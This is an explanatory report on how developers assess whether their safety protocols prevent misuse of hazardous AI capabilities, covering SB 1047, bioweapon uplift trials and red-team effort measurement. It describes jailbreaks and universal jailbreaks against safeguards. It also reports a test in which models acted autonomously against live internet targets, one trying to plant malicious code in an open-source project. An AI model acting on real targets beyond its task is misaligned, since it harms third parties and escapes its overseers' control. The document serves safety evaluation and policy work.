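# Assessing the risk that an AI developer's safety and security protocol fails to prevent misuse of hazardous capabilities

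## What the assessment is and where the requirement comes from

Companies that build the most capable AI models keep written rules for managing the models' dangers. These rules cover which tests to run before release, which requests to block, and who may handle the model's files. A company can follow all these rules and still fail to stop a customer or a thief from using a model to cause mass harm. California nearly required developers to estimate the chance of such a failure in writing every year.

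Section 22603(f)(2)(B) of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to assess the risk that complying with its own safety and security protocol "may be insufficient to prevent harms" from its model's hazardous capabilities. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The assessment was part of an annual certification to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification, which also had to give the nature and magnitude of the hazardous capabilities and the results of the developer's tests for them.

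### The bill's definitions

The bill as introduced in the California Legislature defined a safety and security protocol as a developer's documented technical and organisational rules for managing the risks of its models across their life cycle. The rules had to be binding, so a published statement of principles would not have qualified. Nobody at the company could train, run or hold the model, or give outsiders access to it, without complying with the rules.

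A hazardous capability is a model's ability to help bring about any of four kinds of harm, where causing that harm without such a model would be significantly harder:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
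- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The bill used the term "critical harm" for the harms themselves. A model can have a hazardous capability for years without any critical harm occurring, and the assessment concerns what prevents the capability from leading to such harm.

Under the bill, a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. The listed modifications included fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data), giving the model tools, combining it with other software and removing its safeguards. A model that refused every dangerous request could therefore still have a hazardous capability if experts could get dangerous help from it after removing the refusals, so a developer could not cite its safeguards as proof that the capability was absent.

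Developers had to estimate how well they had contained the danger only for models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or performed about as well as such models, and only if they could not make a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that the developer could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications.

### Compliance and sufficiency

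Compliance concerns a developer's conduct, such as whether staff ran the tests and whether the blocking software went live on the date set in the protocol. The bill required protocols specific enough for an outsider to check such things readily, and an auditor with access to the records can usually settle them.

Those measures are sufficient if, carried out perfectly, they would stop a capable and determined person. Judging this requires a forecast, because the answer depends on attackers the developer has never encountered, techniques nobody has found yet, and abilities of the model that the tests may have missed. The company's records cannot settle it, and a clean audit is only weak evidence that the measures are sufficient.

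The liability provisions in the final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), treated the quality of a developer's protocol and the developer's compliance with it as separate factors. A court was to consider both in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but neither was conclusive. The factors were distinct because a company might ignore an excellent protocol or fully comply with a weak one.

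Protection can break down in three ways:

- The protocol omits a threat. A developer tests for help with biological weapons, say, and has no rule at all about attacks on power grids.
- A safeguard performs worse than the developer assumed. A filter stops nearly every dangerous request in testing, and after release someone finds a technique that gets past it.
- A safeguard is not running where it should. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran no biological-weapons filters on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026.

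The last of these does not clearly fit the clause, which concerned the risk that *compliance* with the protocol would fall short. The missing filter is a breach if the protocol required it on that traffic, but if the protocol never mentioned that traffic, the developer complied and the protocol was insufficient. The resulting misuse harms people either way, so an assessor who excludes every lapse in implementation as a matter for the auditors will report too low a risk. Elsewhere, SB 1047 required developers to report critical failures of their controls to the state within 72 hours, but this covers only lapses the developer has found, and an estimate of risk also has to allow for those nobody has found.

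### Assurance and doubt in the same bill

The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that a developer who complied with it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that the safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harms. A developer whose model did have such a capability could rely only on the safeguards. Its protocol therefore had to give assurance that they would be sufficient, and an officer had to sign a separate assessment each year of the risk that they would fail to prevent those harms.

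The two duties are compatible only if assurance means something less than certainty. Under the California Legislature's amended text of 5 June, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The original text had already implied this by barring release only where an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. On this reading, the annual assessment measures the risk that remains despite the assurance. Many opponents read the bill differently. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a common complaint that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, which the text did not require.

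The bill, however, set no limit on how much risk could remain before the assurance failed. The Attorney General could have used a frank estimate of a serious shortfall as evidence that the protocol had never met its standard, and the civil penalty for a first violation ran to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. This gave developers a reason to write a reassuring assessment. By June the certification carried the penalty of perjury, but that was probably only a weak incentive to be frank. Brookings points out that a perjury conviction in California requires a wilful statement that the speaker knew to be false, so an officer who sincerely believed an optimistic estimate had little to fear.

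### From introduction to veto

The clause still had its original wording on 5 June, after six rounds of amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out a redraft of the bill that changed the clause. It changed again in August.

| Version (2024) | Harm the developer had to assess | What the protocol had to offer | Who owed the assessment | Recipient |
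|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Harms from the exercise of hazardous capabilities | Reasonable assurance of no hazardous capability, or of sufficient safeguards | Developers unable to rule out a hazardous capability | Frontier Model Division |
| 5 June | Same | Same, with a note that assurance is not certainty | Same, under a renamed exemption | Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury |
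| 18 June redraft | Critical harms that the model or its derivatives cause | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Every developer of a covered model | Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury |
| Enrolled bill, late August | Critical harms that the model or its derivatives cause or materially enable | Measures that amount to reasonable care against unreasonable risk | Every developer of a covered model | Attorney General, with no new perjury penalty |

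The June redraft removed the term "hazardous capability" and the exemption for developers who could rule one out. Even a company confident that its model was harmless would then have had to give the state an assessment if the model had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train or met a lower threshold for fine-tuned models.

The California Legislature's enrolled bill also dropped the rule about outside experts. It still required the protocol to describe how testing dealt with later modifications, but it now called for a testing procedure that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate". The February version was the better guide for an assessor, because a test with the safeguards switched on cannot distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one with good defences, and those two need very different assessments.

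The enrolled bill kept the comparison with a world without the model, but in another form. Its definition of critical harm excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and required the model to have caused or "materially enabled" the damage. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have considered whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm without the model.

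Calvin explained the August changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. They also changed certifications to statements of compliance, removed the perjury penalty, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Brookings thought the new standard would likely result in "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

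That seems right for the protocol, but the August text may have been an improvement for the annual assessment. A frank estimate alone would no longer have exposed a developer to a civil penalty, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its own risks became a factor in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Candour would still have carried a risk, because after a disaster the assessment would show what the company had known.

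The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The final version of the clause required an assessment of the risk that compliance with the protocol "may be insufficient to prevent" the model or its derivatives from "causing or materially enabling critical harms". The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's first use or release outside testing, and another was due every year while the model remained available.

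Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*). His main objection was that it selected models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" even though smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the risk assessment and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

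The clause seems to have attracted little attention. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the substance of the annual certification as "details of the risks the model may pose", which omits the question of sufficiency. Because the bill did not become law, no California agency issued guidance under it on what a good assessment would contain.

Developers now address this question under other names. California's current law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework for their most capable models and to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse has a section on their "overall sufficiency". Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report evaluates how much catastrophic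 risk the company's AI systems pose.

### The main kinds of safeguard

The oldest and simplest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so every copy of the model has the safeguard. But anyone who holds the weights can remove it with further training. Brookings reported in 2024 that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from leading openly released models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

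A classifier is a separate model that screens what users send, what the main model answers, or both, and blocks whatever it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company's own safety rules led it to develop such filters, which it needed to meet ASL-3, a standard aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Someone has to decide how strict the filter should be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining one to block fewer harmless biology questions while it "would still generally trigger" on harmful ones. All classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, and they screen only the traffic that the developer routes through them.

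Other measures deal with the user. Access controls limit who can use a model or its riskier functions. For example, a developer may vet customers and let an established laboratory ask questions that are blocked for the public. This works as long as the vetting is sound and the approved person stays honest and keeps the password safe. Account bans remove people whom the developer has caught misusing the model.

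Monitoring is meant to catch them. Offline monitoring means reviewing conversations after they happen, and threat intelligence means investigating the people behind suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives case studies of operations, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Because the review comes after the conversation, monitoring is better suited to stopping a project that takes months than a single dangerous answer.

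Developers also try to find holes in their safeguards before attackers do. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders to get past its safeguards and report how they did it. Rapid response means closing a hole once somebody has found it, and its value depends on how long the hole stays open.

The other safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secure. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, beyond the reach of the developer's classifiers, bans and monitoring, and can then remove the model's refusals. SB 1047 therefore called for developers to guard against "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the same safeguards by choice. As a last resort, the bill called for developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, switching a model off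 promptly, but in the California Legislature's final text this covered only the copies that the developer still controlled.

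## Estimating the harm a model could enable without safeguards

To determine how strong the safeguards need to be, an assessor first assumes that they have all failed, then estimates how much more likely a critical harm would become if a determined person could misuse the model freely. Developers study this with a pre-mitigation model, a version with its safeguards removed, and they call the increase in a person's chance of causing harm "uplift". Where uplift is negligible, modest safeguards may be enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes this case for the company's less capable models, which Anthropic thinks would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them.

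### Choosing the harms

SB 1047 gave developers a list of harms, but a company that writes its own protocol has to choose which harms to cover. It probably won't test for or safeguard against the ones it leaves out.

Anthropic looks for threats that are highly likely, could cause great damage, and involve AI in a clear role beyond what other technologies already allow. It gives higher priority to threats that come with little warning. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern.

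On this basis the company left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main analysis. The main obstacle to building those is access to materials, whereas knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons. The company puts biological threats with pandemic potential first, because reaching the same scale with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, and the authorities might notice the early ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise recommends that evaluations concentrate on capabilities tied to large-scale harm, since a capability such as predicting a protein's structure is far from enough to produce a dangerous organism.

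According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), this focus on pandemics means that assessments often overlook the spread of chemical weapons and toxins. The focus makes sense for a research team with limited time. It is harder to defend in an assessment of critical harms as SB 1047 defined them, because a chemical attack could cause mass casualties while harming far fewer people than a pandemic.

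Neither of Anthropic's two Risk Reports, from February and August 2026, has a chapter on cyber misuse. Anthropic says it covers only a few risks because it expects close attention to a few to produce more robust safeguards and analyses than thin attention to many. In its case for including biology, it adds that people can mount defences against cyberattacks, whereas robust defences against biological and chemical weapons are difficult to build.

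### Naming the actors

A model that is useless to one attacker can be valuable to another. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, sorts possible attackers into five levels. The lowest level is one to five people with a basic home set-up, $10,000 to $1 million, and no more than an undergraduate degree. The highest is a world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, probably state backing, and a budget that may reach $10 billion.

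Novices, of whom there are very many, need skills that experts already have. A state programme has those skills but might want speed or new ideas. Righetti studied lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could change their chances more.

Anthropic separately assesses individuals or small groups who want a known weapon and moderately resourced teams with expert backing who want a new and worse one. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not give either group substantial help with new weapons. By June it had assessed a newer model, Mythos 5. It still judged that this model fell below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The analysis should also cover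 states. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which access to a frontier model's raw capabilities could accelerate.

Records of real misuse help an assessor see who is trying to misuse models, but they lag behind the technology. In the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, all but one of the actors used models less capable than its Fable and Mythos classes. An assessor who finds few recorded cases can therefore conclude little about what the newest models could enable.

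### Tracing the pathway

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a threat by its actor, means of harm and target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The assessor chooses harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, gives evidence that these tasks predict real ability, and tests whether the model lets the non-expert perform like someone one skill tier higher.

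Goemans and colleagues suggest beginning with the threats that require the least skill, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works only for known kinds of attack, so they would also have the developer watch for novel attacks after release and revise the assessment when one appears.

Righetti identifies three difficult steps where a future model might help a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic: finding a suitable pathogen, obtaining materials and working for months without detection, and doing the laboratory work. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any one of these steps stops every attempt today. Removing one barrier raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can multiply it. An assessor who tests each step alone and finds only slight help at each may therefore underestimate the harm the model could enable.

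### The world without the model

A dangerous answer matters less if the attacker could have found it with a search engine. The comparison in SB 1047's definition therefore requires an estimate of what people can do without the model. In a trial, this estimate usually comes from a control group.

The trial's result depends on what the control group may use. The trial measures what AI adds if the control group has the internet but no AI, or what this developer's models add if the group can also use other companies' models. Anthropic says that the control group in its planning trial had the internet but not Anthropic's models, so it is unclear whether the group could use competitors' models.

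For society as a whole, the baseline is mostly a matter of judgement because bioterrorism has been so rare. Righetti estimates the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, without further help from AI, at about 0.15%, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts say uplift is difficult to measure because of uncertain biological data, variation between places and the role of hands-on laboratory skill. This difficulty makes credible baselines harder to set.

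### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the easiest evidence to gather. They can show that a model contains the relevant knowledge, but to cause harm, a person would still have to ask the right questions and act on the answers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses such automated tests as proxies to indicate when fuller evaluations are warranted.

In an agentic task, the model works through a long job itself, often with software tools. Success shows that the model can sustain work on a computer and correct its mistakes, which separate questions cannot test. It does not show that a novice could put the result into practice in a laboratory.

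In expert red teaming, specialists question the model for days and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can recognise plausible answers that would fail in practice, but the judgments come from only a few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic assessment, says that the assessment's human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

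A controlled uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. It is the most direct of the four methods because it measures what people achieve. It is also slow and expensive, and the participants have to work on substitutes for the real, dangerous task.

The February report contains all four kinds of evidence. Where Anthropic had not run a test on one of the two models it was comparing, or another model had scored higher, it used the other model's result.

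| Test | Opus 4.6 or stand-in | Sonnet 4 or stand-in | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the controls (Opus 4) | 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times | Controls 25%; threshold 2.8 times |
| Expert red teaming | Substantially increased risk in parts of the pathway; critical errors remained (Opus 4) | Some improvement, too little to increase harms | None |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | Threshold 0.8 |
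| Long virology task 2 | 0.912 | 0.635 | Threshold 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) | Human experts 0.221 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Above the human baseline on all four | Near it on three, well below on one | Human baseline |

In the planning trial, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63%, with an uncertainty of 13 points. Anthropic had set a threshold ratio of 2.8 for its stricter ASL-3 protections, which corresponds to a score of 70%. Because 70% is well within the uncertainty, the trial cannot establish that Opus 4 was below the threshold. However, every participant with Opus 4 made critical errors, which suggests a lower risk.

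Given an uncertain result, Anthropic sensibly applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical education.

### Carrying evidence over from an older model

Anthropic did not rerun the planning trial on Opus 4.6. It says it reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it has to choose between ASL-3 protections and the lighter ASL-2 ones. Any model that matches or exceeds Opus 4 on automated tests gets the ASL-3 protections without a new trial.

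If Opus 4 helped people plan, a more capable successor with the same training data and tools probably helps at least as much, so the Opus 4 trial supports keeping the safeguards. It does not show that Opus 4.6 gives only 2.53 times the control score. That figure is closer to a lower bound, and an assessor who used it as the central estimate for the newer model would probably underestimate the risk.

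A reassuring result for one model can also apply to a weaker model with similar training, but applying it to a stronger model requires a separate argument. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from Opus 4.5, so experience with one can inform expectations about the other. That argument covers a single step between neighbouring models, while the planning trial dates from Opus 4, more than one release earlier. Several small differences can add up to a large one, and Anthropic had doubts about Mythos 5 only four months after it was fairly confident about Opus 4.6.

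Before reusing a trial's result, an assessor should check that the new model does no better on the automated tests than the model in the trial, that it has no important new tools, and that the likely attackers are no more skilled at using AI. If any of these checks fails, the old result can still show that a danger exists, but the assessor needs to measure its size again or allow a wide margin of error.

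### From plans to laboratory work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory rather than on paper. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or teacher.

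Access to the models did not raise the share of participants who completed the three core tasks, which was 5.2% with AI (4 of 77) and 6.6% without it (5 of 76). Participants with AI did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

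So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Beginners found one task, growing cells, easier than expected and others much harder. The researchers would have been badly wrong if they had relied on anyone's guess about the baseline instead of measuring it.

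A newer model does not explain the gap between this result and Anthropic's planning trial, because participants in the laboratory could also use Opus 4. Several other differences probably do:

- A plan with one fatal mistake can still earn most of the marks, while the same mistake in a laboratory can ruin the whole experiment. The critical errors in Anthropic's trial fit this explanation.
- Novices often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. The models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents for one task, and participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than the others.
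- Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.
- Many participants may have used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects the public. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One case cannot show how often such people succeed, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. The unexpectedly good results in growing cells also suggest that some practical skills are easier to acquire than experts think.

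The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and they did not ask participants to set up a laboratory or carry out the whole project.

### From scores to expected harm

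Righetti, who also worked on the laboratory trial, gets from a trial result to a number of deaths using six quantities: how many people there are of a given type, what share could make the virus in a laboratory, what share would get past other obstacles and the authorities, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

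The calculation compares today's world with one in which AI has passed two thresholds. The first is passed when a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The second is passed when AI can help produce attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. The calculation assumes no safeguards in either world.

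| Quantity | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People with a STEM bachelor's degree | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share of them able to make the virus | 1% | 11% |
| Share of them who would try in a year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, all groups | 0.15% | 1.05% |
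| Expected deaths per year, all groups | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Righetti made similar estimates for biologists with doctorates and for people without a STEM degree, then added the estimates for all the groups. The totals come from simulations that draw each quantity from a range, so multiplying the central values does not reproduce them exactly. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, partly because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

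The trial provides direct evidence for only one of these rows, the share of people able to make the virus. The others come from case studies, comparisons with other crimes and accidents, interviews and forecasts. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work estimated 8,000 expected deaths a year with AI past both thresholds, with a range of 550 to 250,000. Because this range is so wide, the method is more useful for showing which assumption two people disagree about than for producing a single figure.

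In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues observed slightly fewer completions with AI, but the upper end of their range for the core sequence was 2.62 times the control group's rate of 6.6%. That would be about 17%, an increase of more than ten percentage points. The tasks were simpler than Righetti's threshold requires, so the comparison is rough, but the results don't rule out an effect of the size that worried Righetti.

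### A cyber example

In cyber misuse, the model can carry out much of an attack itself, and no laboratory work is needed to turn its advice into harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran one challenge 122 times on several models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of the same name, models acted autonomously against real targets on the live internet in ten of the runs. Mythos 5, running without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project.

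This is direct evidence that models without safeguards can attempt parts of a real attack. But the rate of ten in 122 measures how often the models strayed onto real targets. It could greatly understate the danger from misuse, because someone who wanted an attack would ask for one. The test also does not measure uplift, because it has no comparison with attackers working without the models. To judge whether misuse could cause $500 million of damage, an assessor would still have to estimate who would attack, how well the target defends itself and how long recovery would take.

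Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. According to the commentary, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release because of its offensive cyber capability. The company evidently takes the danger seriously, which makes the missing chapter on cyber misuse harder to justify. Its wish to concentrate on a few risks explains why the list is short, but doesn't replace an estimate of that risk.

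### Where these estimates go wrong

Weak elicitation, or failing to bring out what a model can do, makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators may use poor instructions, omit useful tools or leave refusals switched on. Even with the safeguards removed, tests may underestimate the harm a model could enable. Anthropic excluded some dangerous material from its models' training data, and it accepts that a sophisticated thief with the weights could plausibly undo this by further training. Tests on the developer's own copy would miss any ability gained that way.

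Saturated tests cause a different problem: once every model beats the human experts, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Anthropic now reports scores on the image-based virology questions only to track the trend. A developer whose model scores high on a saturated test should run a harder one or, if it has none, widen the range of its estimate.

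Many assessments also leave no margin for later improvement. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial gained access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before it ended. Zvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the report's coverage date of 15 July already seemed old. An estimate that has to last until the next assessment should allow for better tools and more skilled users. Goemans and colleagues would ask for even more foresight when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot effectively withdraw them afterwards.

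Finally, an estimate may leave out whole pathways to harm. Righetti's figures cover lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, and exclude state programmes and weapons such as anthrax, so they are better treated as a lower bound for biological risk. Models other than chatbots also matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that researchers needed only hours to turn a drug-discovery model into one that listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. An assessor can reasonably set some pathways aside, but should name each one and give the reason, so that nobody mistakes an unexamined risk for a low one.

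## Testing how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards

An assessor who finds that a model could enable a critical harm must then find out how well the safeguards keep people from getting that help. Testers measure effort, meaning the time, skill and money a person needs to get the model to reliably answer harmful requests. A pass or fail result would be of little use, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But one system took its experts ten minutes and another took more than seven hours.

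### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step procedure for developers. The underlying paper, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a short template that turns the steps into concrete questions. A developer who completed all five steps would produce roughly the following document (the examples are invented).

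| Step | What the developer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | What the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions | A person without laboratory training must not get sustained help with a biological weapon |
| 2. Safeguards plan | Each safeguard and its purpose | Refusal training, classifiers on every request, identity checks, daily updates |
| 3. Evidence | The tests, who ran them and the results | An outside red team's times, and scores on a fixed set of requests |
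| 4. Reassessment plan | When and how to test again | Every quarter, and before any change to the classifiers |
| 5. Justification | Why the evidence and the plan together meet the requirements | Getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save |

The first step is to turn a rule about users into a claim that a tester can disprove. A usage policy may forbid malicious cyberattacks, but people breaking that rule doesn't disprove it. AISI would therefore have the developer write that the safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks.

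For the second step, AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, from access safeguards, which keep attackers off the system. Maintenance safeguards keep both working as new attacks appear. The procedure does not cover protection of the model's weights against theft, so an assessor has to examine that separately.

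The evidence can come from attacks on the whole system or on one component, from fixed sets of requests, or from AI models that search for weaknesses automatically. AISI wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or check the developer's. It also sees value in showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

None of these steps sets a minimum standard, so a developer could complete them all after choosing a requirement so weak that almost any safeguard would meet it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that developers also need to decide what to measure and which thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to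 compare one model's with another's. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk.

### Fixed questions and live attackers

The simplest test is to give a model a fixed list of harmful requests. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test in which Tech against Terrorism, a London-based organisation, put 627 requests to 134 models. All but two of the models gave some information useful for a mass-casualty attack or for building deadly weapons. When a model answers such requests as they stand, that is good evidence that its safeguards are weak, because an attacker needs no skill to get the information. If a model refused most of the list, that would be much weaker evidence that its safeguards are strong, because a real attacker can keep rewording a request until the model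 answers. In the same test, the share of requests that got a usable answer varied almost ninefold with the wording around the request.

A test set of only harmful requests rewards a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. One of its tests checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Developers are most likely to have prepared for those techniques, so to learn what a determined person could do, a developer has to pay people to try to get past the safeguards.

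### Measuring effort with a red team

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, designed a test of this kind for a hypothetical developer. They assume the attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the attack, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. Some requests may be too dangerous to show to a red team. The developer can replace these with safer ones if it has trained its safeguards to refuse the replacements just as thoroughly. The staff who build the safeguards do not see the set, because they might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests and fail to block similar ones.

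A red team then tries to get the information out of the model. The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and may add members of the public through a bounty. Red-teamers may phrase requests however they like and start with the easiest-looking ones. They can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. These terms deliberately favour the red team. A real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order, so the test will tend to understate the effort a novice would need, which is safer than overstating it.

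For each request, the red-teamer submits the relevant parts of the model's output, and a grader scores them from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the pre-mitigation model would give). The scale is useful because some techniques that get past safeguards also make the model's answers worse. A yes-or-no grader would count a vague answer to a forbidden question as a full success, but on this scale it might score 0.2.

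In the main version of Clymer and colleagues' test, red-teamers do not know the right answers beforehand, but they may submit an answer as often as once every five minutes and learn their score each time. This again makes their job easier than that of a novice attacker, who may lose weeks by acting on a wrong answer without realizing it is wrong.

The test produces one curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Suppose that on one system every request takes another two hours of work, so E(1) is 2 hours and E(30) is 60 hours. On another system, a red-teamer has no success for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils 30 requests in the next two hours. E(1) is then about 40 hours and E(30) is 42 hours. The second system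 is much better protected against someone with one request, but someone with 30 will get answers to all of them sooner on it. Anyone who later copies the jailbreak will skip the first 40 hours.

The developer finally combines the curves into a distribution, which it can feed into a model of how far the delay reduces the risk.

### Why bans and patches need their own tests

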